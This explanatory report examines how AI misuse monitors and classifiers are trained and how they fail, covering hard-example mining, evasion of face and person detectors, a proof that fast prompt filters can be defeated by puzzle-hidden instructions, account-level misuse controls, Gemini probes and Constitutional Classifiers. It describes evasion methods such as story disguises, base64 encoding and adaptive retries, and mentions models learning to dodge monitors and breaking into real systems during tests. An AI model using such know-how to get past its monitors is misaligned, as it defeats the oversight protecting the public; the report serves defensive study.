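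Both theorems would apply if *D* contained every possible text and someone could label them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, a finite number that no attacker can increase. But the algorithm may stop only after a search of all of *D* finds no new hard example. Nobody can search that many texts, although Viola and Jones could search 350 million windows. A developer who looks for missed attacks and finds none therefore can't tell whether none exist or the search missed them.

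Even if the training set stayed fixed, the best weights could still leave errors. Suppose 100 people ask a monitor the same question about how a nerve agent acts on the body. Ninety are students, and ten want to make the agent. The wording is identical, so all 100 requests get the same score *s*. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights and the constant *c*, the total loss is

10 max(0, 1 − *s*) + 90 max(0, 1 + *s*).

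The loss is smallest at *s* = −1, where it equals 20. At that score the monitor lets everyone through, including all ten attackers. At *s* = +1 it would catch the ten attackers but also flag the ninety students, for a loss of 180. More mining cannot help, because the ten missed attacks are already in the training data. The algorithm stops when every hard example is in the cache, though the monitor may still misclassify some of them.

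### People who hid from detectors

Face and person detectors have also had opponents, though usually not the ones their developers trained them to handle. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones face detector. He reports in *CV Dazzle* that he tested five looks against four pre-trained versions of the detector from OpenCV, a free software library, and that the detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs with passport-style lighting, so they don't show how well the looks would have worked on a busy street.

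Mining thousands of photographs of ordinary scenery had taught the detector nothing about unusual faces. More surprisingly, it had evidently not prepared the detector for images designed to cause false alarms. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (McCoyd and Wagner, 2016) presents constructed images that the detector classed as faces although no person would. The detector still classed some of them as faces after they had been printed and photographed.

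Harvey's looks stopped working because the detectors changed. Security systems had dropped the Viola-Jones method by about 2016, and Harvey has advised against wearing the original looks since then. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016) found that Facebook's newer detector still detected faces in some examples of Harvey's style and of glasses built to confuse cameras. Scarves lowered its detection rate to 88% in one collection of photographs and 57% in another. One simple alteration to the photographs lowered the rate to about 2%, although people could still see the faces. Wilber and colleagues tested the detector from outside, so they could not tell whether Facebook had used mining.

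Later researchers tried neural-network detectors:

- **MTCNN** finds faces with a cascade of three networks, and its developers trained it with a form of online hard example mining. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, hid faces from it in real video using printed patterns. The patterns worked poorly on people whose pictures the researchers had not used to design them.
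- **YOLOv2** finds many kinds of object, and its developers did not use hard negative mining. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used a printed pattern to hide people from it. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the pattern reduced recall from 100% to 26%, while a patch of random noise reduced it only to 87%. The starting figure is 100% because they counted the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as correct.
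- **Faster R-CNN** usually learns from randomly sampled background. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, designed a pattern using only YOLOv2 and then tried it on a version of Faster R-CNN. Average precision for people fell from 82% to 22%. A plain grey patch lowered it to 50%, so simply covering part of the body accounted for a good deal of the drop.
- **RetinaNet** is the detector for which Lin and colleagues devised focal loss, so its training concentrated on hard examples. The patterns that Wu and colleagues designed for other detectors substantially reduced its accuracy too.

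The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) divides person detectors into three groups and describes physical attacks on all three. Detectors trained with hard negative mining failed, as did detectors trained without it, so mining probably didn't cause the weakness, but it clearly didn't fix it.

Both Kaziakhmedov and colleagues and Thys and colleagues could inspect the detector they were attacking, an advantage that users of a commercial AI system lack. But the detectors had a protection that a monitor lacks if it gives each exchange a single score. A detector may consider thousands of overlapping boxes around one person, and Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

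The developers had not trained these detectors on earlier attempts to evade them, so the record shows that mining hard negatives from passive scenery gives little protection against deliberate evasion. It doesn't show what would have happened if the developers had mined the evasion attempts, as Anthropic does with jailbreaks.

There is also reason for pessimism about that. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, some trained on attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one.

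### A limit on fast filters

An attacker needs to disguise a request in a way that the model can decode but the monitor can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models such disguises exist and no fast filter can detect them.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. A time-lock puzzle seals a message quickly, but opening it takes a long computation that cannot be shared among many computers. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

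*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after dividing an enormous power of *r* by *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes. The only known method without those primes is to start with *r* and square it *t* times, one squaring after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent. If *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

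In the proof, an attacker encodes a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough to solve it and so can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is widely believed but unproven. It also assumes that there are many different innocent prompts and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. The filter must run much faster than the model, which is realistic because a monitor as large as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. Finally, the filter may learn by sending prompts to the model, but it has no access to the model's internal workings. The theorem therefore doesn't cover probes, which do have that access.

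The result is also about the worst case. Ball and colleagues prove that fast prompt filters fail for at least one model, which they construct by adding a procedure that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the contents. The theorem doesn't show that a commercial chatbot behaves this way, or how often a real monitor would fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical oddity to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

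The theorem rules out a general promise that a prompt filter that uses little compute can protect any model. We can conclude much less from it about a monitor that also reads the answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such monitors, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build.

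Two further theorems concern a model that cooperates with a malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key. They rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions and show that far more powerful filters also fail. They matter little for an ordinary misuse monitor, because its operator wants the model to refuse, but they are more worrying if the model itself is trying to evade the monitor.

### The surrounding system decides

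The monitor couldn't tell the ten attackers from the 90 students because they all asked the nerve-agent question in the same words, but their accounts might differ in useful ways. One attacker may have asked last week where to buy the ingredients, or may have refused to give a name. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that developers can use this kind of information, along with the power to close accounts, to prevent catastrophic misuse even with monitors that are fairly easy to fool.

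The number of tries matters enormously. Suppose a monitor misses one attack in 1,000, and the outcome of each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attacks gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Tries | Chance that at least one attack gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A monitor with 99.9% recall would look excellent in almost any published test, but it gives almost no protection against someone who can try 5,000 times without consequences. If the operator closes an account after the first flagged attack, the same person needs about 1,000 accounts on average to get one attack through. Checking passports or payment details then makes a large difference, even though the classifier is the same.

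Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker who keeps sending the same failed prompt will do worse than the table suggests, while one who learns from each refusal will do better, which is a reason to limit feedback as well as tries.

Anthropic's red-teaming figures are more encouraging than the table, but they count successes that are harder to achieve than getting a single attack past the monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted strategies that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers found two such strategies in 226,000 queries against one version of the defence. If discoveries came at random at that rate, 5,000 queries would have about a 4% chance of producing one. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because the estimate is based on only two discoveries.

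Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt wrote with contributions from Shlegeris, assumes that people without top expertise would need hundreds or thousands of answers from a model to build a biological weapon, which would give the developer many chances to catch them. The developer would remove advanced biology from the ordinary model's training data and offer it through a separate, more expensive service that requires customers to prove their identity. Several different monitors would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If they found an attempt at bioterrorism, the company would ban the customer and inform the FBI.

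Suppose the monitors catch a dangerous query only 5% of the time, and the project needs 100 queries. The chance of getting all 100 past the monitors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company would catch the customer 99.4% of the time. This customer has to evade the monitors on every query, whereas the attacker in the table needed to succeed only once and faced no penalty for failing.

The calculation again assumes independence, which here favours the defender. Suppose instead that the monitors always catch one attacker in 20 and always miss the other 19, who have found a style that fools them. The monitors still catch 5% of dangerous queries on average, but they stop only 5% of the attackers. A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitors would have this effect. Greenblatt's plan therefore uses varied monitors, some of which see only part of an exchange, so that one trick is less likely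 to fool all of them. Greenblatt also wants to stop attackers from practising on the real system. They could still practise on a copy built from public models, and Greenblatt wants red teams to test whether attacks developed that way would work.

Refusing a suspicious request immediately may prevent harm, but it also shows the attacker that this version of the request failed. Flagging the request silently reveals less, but it lets the answer through while a human decides what to do. Greenblatt suggests also refusing some moderately suspicious requests, or sending them to a weaker model, and acknowledges that this would give attackers some practice.

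The proposal began as a comment Greenblatt wrote in reply to Aidan O'Gara on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. O'Gara had argued that the danger of catastrophic misuse was a strong reason to work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended under attack. Greenblatt agreed that better robustness would help considerably, but thought that the robustness of Claude 2 and GPT-4, leading models at the time, would be enough for this plan.

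O'Gara liked the plan but objected that it still relied on automated monitors. If attackers could fool them, people would have to read far more of the traffic. O'Gara estimated that having people read every query from a $20-a-month chatbot subscriber would cost $6.25 to $18.75 a month, depending on wages. Greenblatt answered that people would need to read only the most suspicious 0.01% to 1% of queries.

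Reviewing even a small share of exchanges can take many hours. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.1% is 10,000 exchanges. At the 15 seconds O'Gara allowed for each query, reviewing them would take about 42 hours of work a day. Expert review at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. The plan looks much more affordable for a small, expensive biology service than for a general chatbot.

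By the end of the exchange, their views were close. O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might be fairly effective, but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system and that attacks might improve. Greenblatt had already proposed a test, which a system would pass if a red team of biology and AI experts could not make about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without a very high chance of getting caught.

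The plan has serious limits. It doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because their users need no account and nobody monitors them. It also depends on how much help an attacker needs. If ten good answers were enough, monitors that catch 5% of dangerous queries would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. Greenblatt considers this less likely but calls it a possible crux. A large number of attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt proposes tightening the system or shutting it down once more than three investigations are open.

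Cybercrime needs different treatment. Greenblatt assumes that AI would mainly make hacking cheaper, so serious damage would take a very large number of queries. Keeping criminal queries below about 100,000 might be enough to prevent more than $100 million of damage. The monitor can therefore miss more of them, but the company probably cannot require a passport check for programming help.

Bans and investigations have no direct equivalent for a model that misbehaves on its own. An operator who catches one copy can withdraw all the others, which may be a stronger response than closing an account. But if training penalises a model for being flagged, the model gets many thousands of chances to evade the monitor, with feedback on each. The plan is designed above all to deny human attackers that many attempts and that feedback.

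### Four questions on which the predictions differ

**Does training on known attacks help a monitor catch kinds of attack missing from its training data?** If the results from hard negative mining carry over to monitors, a language model's general features should keep recall high on these new attacks, but recall should fall sharply once someone targets the gaps in the training data if an adaptive attacker breaks the analogy. Greenblatt's plan can still work after a sharp fall, but not if recall drops to nearly zero on some usable attack strategy.

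**Can developers train on missed attacks without making the monitor flag more harmless requests?** Sharma and colleagues expect the permitted topics in the constitution to keep false alarms down. The nerve-agent example suggests that some attacks and harmless requests can't be told apart by wording alone. A system with human reviewers can tolerate more false alarms, but only as many as the reviewers have time to read.

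**Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining make successful attacks rarer, or only change which attacks succeed?** Language, unlike a fixed set of photographs, may offer attackers an almost unlimited supply of disguises. If so, each repair may only lead them to switch to another. Retraining could still help the defender if each new disguise took longer to find or made the model less useful.

A model rewarded in training for avoiding its monitor's flags could learn misconduct that the monitor misses. A monitor that relies on general features could make this harder, but thousands of attempts with feedback could make it easier. Limits on accounts and tries don't help during training, so the outcome depends on how the developer uses the monitor there.

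## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Before developers can train a monitor on an attack it missed, they have to find that attack among millions of harmless exchanges that nobody reads. They can't label all unflagged traffic as harmless, because some of it is harmful. Researchers training pedestrian detectors didn't have this problem, because they could use photographs that had no people in them.

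Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges rarely finds missed attacks. In the imagined service with 10 million exchanges a day, a monitor with 90% recall misses ten attacks a day. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 50% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 670,000, which would take nearly 2,800 hours at 15 seconds each.

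A targeted search does better, but it can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. They missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed this set only while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

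Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases again is a sensible check on recall, but four cases are too few to estimate it precisely, because a scan with an 80% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 41% of the time.

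### A second searcher

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also had Claude look for misuse in its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

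The method needs little extra computation because it can reuse the results stored when Claude processed the conversation. It adds less than 2%, according to a Chinese news account of the work, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). A separate safety model that reprocesses the whole conversation can add nearly 25%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they are not quite recall. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, or 624, its true recall could be between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the other 200 it catches.

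The lower end of that range may be more realistic, because Claude learned the task from a stronger model. Claude Mythos Preview wrote the example assessments, and a later stage of training rewarded Claude partly for giving similar priority scores. 凤凰网 notes that Claude will therefore tend to miss whatever its teacher misses. A second searcher helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the monitor it checks, and two models from one company may share quite a few mistakes.

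Even so, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one business customer, and in September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. The system groups flags by organisation every night, which makes a 1% false-alarm rate much less of a problem. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 harmless exchanges would produce about ten false flags, so a customer with 300 flags from the same number of exchanges would stand out.

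Anthropic has used what it finds this way to improve its other classifiers. This is hard-example mining in which a second model does the search. The method suits misuse by users better than misbehaviour by models, because a model that deceives people in its answers could also lie when it assesses those answers.

### Redwood's injury classifier

A developer who has collected attacks that the monitor missed can retrain it on them and see whether new attacks become harder to find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) describes how Redwood Research did this in 2022 with a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then had to block any sentence that added a physical injury to a character. The researchers aimed for zero failures because the task stood in for settings where one mistake could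 be catastrophic.

The researchers began with a classifier trained on fan fiction and attacked it in three ways. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries, using a web page that displayed the classifier's score, and could submit a passage once its score fell below 0.05. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each kind of attack, other workers labelled the results and the researchers trained a new classifier.

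| Source of training passages | Number | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The third row shows a risk of automated searches for missed attacks. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that got past the classifier, and nearly four in five of these were not injurious. Many probably got past because paraphrasing had removed the injury. Someone had to read every one, and without that check the classifier would have learned to block thousands of harmless sentences.

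Retraining roughly doubled the time it took to fool the classifier. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 31 to 67. The classifiers were all trained on the same number of passages, so the improvement didn't come from more data.

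Some of the protection carried over from one method of attack to another. Classifiers trained only on handwritten passages and paraphrases were harder to fool with the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier classifiers, while passages that fooled the final one also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. The remaining failures were therefore mostly old weaknesses that nobody had yet found, rather than new ones created by retraining.

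Even at 26 minutes per failure, a contractor could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with about 37 against the original classifier. The failures contractors found did become milder. In a sample of ten against the original classifier, the worst mentioned a character who had lost a hand. In a sample against the final classifier, the worst only implied that somebody's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced more blatant injuries, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. The classifier had become harder to fool with the kinds of attacks it had been trained on.

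On ordinary story passages, retraining made no measurable difference. Each classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages, too few to show whether any classifier was better. All of them used an extremely strict threshold and blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. That is workable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would drive users away.

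Ziegler's later retrospective for Redwood, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), was blunter than the paper. The team had fallen well short of its original aim. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated blatant failures. Ziegler didn't regard this as proof that the approach fails, because better training choices might have given better results. That seems fair, since the classifier had 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and probably lacked the reading comprehension needed to classify some of the passages it let through.

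### When text written to fool a model helps

Other researchers used the same kind of loop to build better training data, a practice called adversarial data collection. People write examples that the current model gets wrong, and the researchers train the next model on them. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 reached conclusions about this practice that look inconsistent at first.

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators spent four rounds trying to fool a detector of online hate. The resulting dataset has about 40,000 texts, including about 15,000 small edits of other texts. Many of these edits turned a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse. Detectors trained on the later rounds were harder for the annotators to trick. They also did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular abilities, such as telling hateful uses of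 a word from harmless ones.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reported more discouraging results. It randomly assigned workers to write either questions that fooled a model or ordinary questions. Models trained on the questions written to fool usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources. Random assignment makes the comparison unusually clean. Workers who have to fool a model may settle on the few kinds of question that reliably do so, which would make their questions less varied than ordinary ones.

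Wallace, Williams and colleagues thought earlier studies had stopped after too few rounds of collecting adversarial examples and retraining the model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), they ran 20 rounds on a task where a model must judge whether one statement follows from another. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and grammar.

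The difference in the number of rounds probably explains much of the difference in results. In one round, people exploit whichever weakness is easiest, and the training data fills up with it. Over 20 rounds, each repair forces them to find other weaknesses, so the data gradually covers more of the task. Wallace and colleagues also used only a small set of source paragraphs, which the data could cover well, whereas the requests people send to a chatbot are not limited to a small set.

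The tests differed too. Vidgen and colleagues tested for the abilities that hate detection requires, and Wallace and colleagues tested on expert-written examples about the same paragraphs. Kaushik and colleagues included questions from quite different sources, where a narrow training set would hurt performance most. Their result is the more relevant warning for a monitor, since its developers can't choose the subjects or style of the next attack.

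### Attacks written by a machine

Redwood's contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure by hand, but a language model can write hundreds of candidates in that time. Chen and colleagues built their mining loop, HASTE, on this idea. They started with about 4,500 malicious prompts and set 1,000 of them aside for testing. GPT-4o wrote variations on the rest, and a second model judged whether GPT-4o's responses to those variations were harmful. The next round started from the prompts that fooled an existing detector.

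The detector's accuracy on the generated test prompts fell from 95.9% to 37.0% after one round of mining with paraphrasing. Nine more rounds lowered it only to 31.8%. Paraphrasing without mining lowered accuracy only to about 66%.

The harder prompts were only slightly better as training data. The original detector was 82.1% accurate on a mix of held-out prompts and harmless ones. Retraining after five rounds of the most aggressive mining raised its accuracy to 93.6%, while five rounds of paraphrasing without mining raised it to 93.9%. Mining did improve the detector faster than plain generation, which needed ten rounds to reach 92.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too easy to reveal the deeper robustness they hoped for.

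Retraining also reduced false alarms more than it improved the detection of attacks, although the phrase "hardening defences" suggests the opposite. The original detector caught between 92.8% and 97.6% of each type of attack in the test, and retraining with mined prompts added at most about six percentage points. The original passed only 70.4% of harmless prompts, while the best retrained versions passed about 90%. The remaining false-alarm rate of about 10% would still be far too high for live traffic.

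When the researchers changed the wording, spacing and format of the test prompts, the original detector flagged 72% of the harmless ones, so its high recall meant little. Retraining again brought the false-alarm rate down to about 10%, but in one version recall on role-play attacks fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. That may well be a good trade, but it is weak evidence that mining helps catch more attacks.

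Chen and colleagues scored the retrained detectors on the 1,000 test prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts, and did not run a new search for prompts that evade the retrained detectors. Redwood measured the time needed to find the next failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. Together, the two projects suggest that training on some attacks makes others in the same family, meaning those that use the same kind of disguise, easier to catch or slower to find, but that a determined searcher can keep finding more.

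### Gaps that no opponent made

A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar cases when nobody is trying to fool it. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) tested leading pedestrian detectors on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The detectors did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but their performance dropped sharply on the others, which had different streets, crowds, lighting and cameras.

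A general object detector that hadn't been adapted for pedestrians handled the move to a new city better than specialist pedestrian detectors. Training on a larger and more varied set of pictures also helped. The specialist detectors had apparently become good at their benchmark in ways that didn't carry over.

Google DeepMind found a similar gap in coverage when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on short requests and tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary computer code. A simple probe missed 99.1% of the attacks hidden in these long inputs, compared with 13.7% of those in short inputs.

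The simple probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the request has 50 tokens that each score +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is +0.25, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the same request.

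Kramár and colleagues closed this gap in two ways. They trained one probe on long inputs, which raised the cost of training 22-fold. They also designed a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so that harmless code elsewhere in the input can't lower the score. This probe needed no long training examples. Anthropic similarly closed some gaps in its classifiers by giving them more context.

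Here are the shares of attacks that different classifiers missed:

| Classifier | Short requests | Very long inputs | Multi-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks | Requests hidden in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
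| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The sliding-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, also uses such weights.

### Unfamiliar disguises

The last two columns of the table cover two kinds of disguised attack, and none of the probes had trained on either. The sliding-window probe caught more than 97% of known jailbreaks but missed 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

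Much of this may depend on how much of the original request survives the disguise. The known jailbreaks apply a fixed alteration to a request, such as adding a string of characters at the end, and often leave its wording intact, while a story replaces the wording. This is a guess, but it fits the small changes in the last column. The new design cut misses on long inputs from 87.9% to 3.0% but left misses on stories almost unchanged. Training on long inputs helped somewhat more with stories, but that probe also raised more false alarms on ordinary short requests, so part of the gain may come from a more sensitive setting.

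One variant of the probe missed only 3.9% of the stories but flagged 44% of long, harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues warn that their results have wide margins of error and that some labels are probably wrong. They call the story test "adaptive red teaming", but in the test's final form, Gemini wrote each story in one attempt, without feedback from the classifier under test. An attacker who could try again would presumably do better. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

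Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training as a monitor, missed about half as many stories as the sliding-window probe. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better monitor. Pro also flagged harmless cybersecurity questions less often, which suggests that it had a higher threshold for flagging.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the AI safety centre CeSIA, found a larger gap between general models and commercial guard models, which are classifiers that companies sell or give away to screen prompts. In January and February 2025, the researchers tested several guard models on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They also simply asked general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and these did better overall than the guard models.

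The guard models' failures suggest that they had learned to recognise familiar jailbreak templates. Some products flagged every question inside such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the requests written in base64, a standard and easily reversed text encoding. On some dangerous subjects, including malware, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the undisguised requests. One would expect this pattern if the models were trained on many attacks in jailbreak templates and too few harmless questions in the same templates.

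The comparison was a little unfair to products designed only to detect jailbreaks, because it also tested whether they recognised harmful subjects. Some vendors may also have accepted more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms. The sample was small, the products have changed since, and the researchers had no access to the monitors that the largest AI companies use internally. Still, none of the guard models caught more than 80% of harmful prompts in every category.

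The general models also often answered requests that they had classified as harmful. Their verdicts conflicted with their behaviour on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. A model can evidently recognise a request as harmful even when its refusal training does not stop it from answering, which helps explain why Anthropic gets useful results by asking Claude for a verdict after it has answered.

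Self-assessment also provides the best evidence here that a monitor can generalise to subjects missing from its training. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on them. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed between about 80% and more than 90%, 凤凰网 reports. Claude already knew what fraud was, so it didn't need labelled examples to recognise it. The ability depended heavily on model size, with recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rising from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest.

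This supports the prediction that mining will carry over to AI monitors, but most of the benefit comes from the general model rather than from mining. Knowledge of what counts as harmful transfers best across families of attack. The ability to recognize harm in a new disguise transfers much less reliably, and training on old disguises can teach a weak classifier to look for the disguise instead of the harm.

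The same self-assessment system did poorly when Anthropic tested using it to block attacks. Blocking every conversation that Claude flagged reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts failed and reword them. Anthropic therefore runs the system silently after each answer, so attackers don't get that feedback.

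## One defence through successive versions: Constitutional Classifiers

Claude's self-assessment comes after the answer, too late to stop anyone from reading it. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to block dangerous answers while the model is still writing them. Anthropic described the first version in January 2025 and has changed the design several times since. Red-teamers attacked most of the versions, and Anthropic published how often the attacks succeeded, so we can follow one defence through a series of repairs.

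### Hard negatives written in advance

The classifiers are named after their constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden topics that language models use to write the training data. An automated red team, also a language model, adds more attacks.

The permitted list for the chemical-weapons classifiers includes purifying natural gas, ordering a product on Amazon and "increasing concentration when working". Each of these harmless entries shares a word, but little else, with an entry on the forbidden list, which covers purifying, ordering and concentrating dangerous chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had in effect written down hard negatives before they had a classifier that could misclassify them, whereas Viola and Jones had to search millions of windows for theirs. The permitted list also includes other crimes, such as making counterfeit money, because these classifiers only have to recognise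 chemical weapons.

Generated examples can easily have the wrong label. Many of Redwood's paraphrases, for example, had probably lost the injury in the original. Sharma and colleagues remove answers in which the model refused or went off topic. They also recommend checking that each generated attack still draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model, because training on poor attacks can make the classifier worse.

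More surprisingly, they advise developers to keep the automated red team's harmless queries away from the boundary with harmful ones, where labels become unreliable. Traditional mining looks for cases near the boundary, which was safe because every window in a photograph without faces was certain to be a non-face.

In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained the language model itself to refuse attacks that had worked. This training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

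### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

The first system had two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, and they worked an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total. They had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

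None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but Anthropic then found that a software bug had let participants read up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

Partial answers might still help someone build a weapon, and Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how much. Imagine a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step works 95% of the time, so the project succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Against the classifiers, they assumed, the attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and otherwise gets a half-detailed one, which works only half the time. The overall chance per step is

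0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and 0.77⁵⁰ is about two in a million. The attacker's chance of success has fallen by a factor of roughly 36,000, not far from the five orders of magnitude that Sharma and colleagues report. But the calculation assumes that nobody tries a step twice. If each failed step allows one more independent try, the chance of success rises to about 6.6% with the classifiers and 88% without them, and the factor drops to about 13. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it should carry no more weight than that.

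The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An attack had to look more harmless than nearly half of ordinary requests, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how well a deployable classifier would work.

To reduce the refusals, Sharma and colleagues widened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, and reworded and disguised the training examples in more ways. On the prototype's subject matter, the new classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of a sample of the bounty attacks than the prototype had. Raising the thresholds alone would have let more attacks through, so the classifiers must have become better at telling attacks from ordinary questions. The test was fairly easy, though, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

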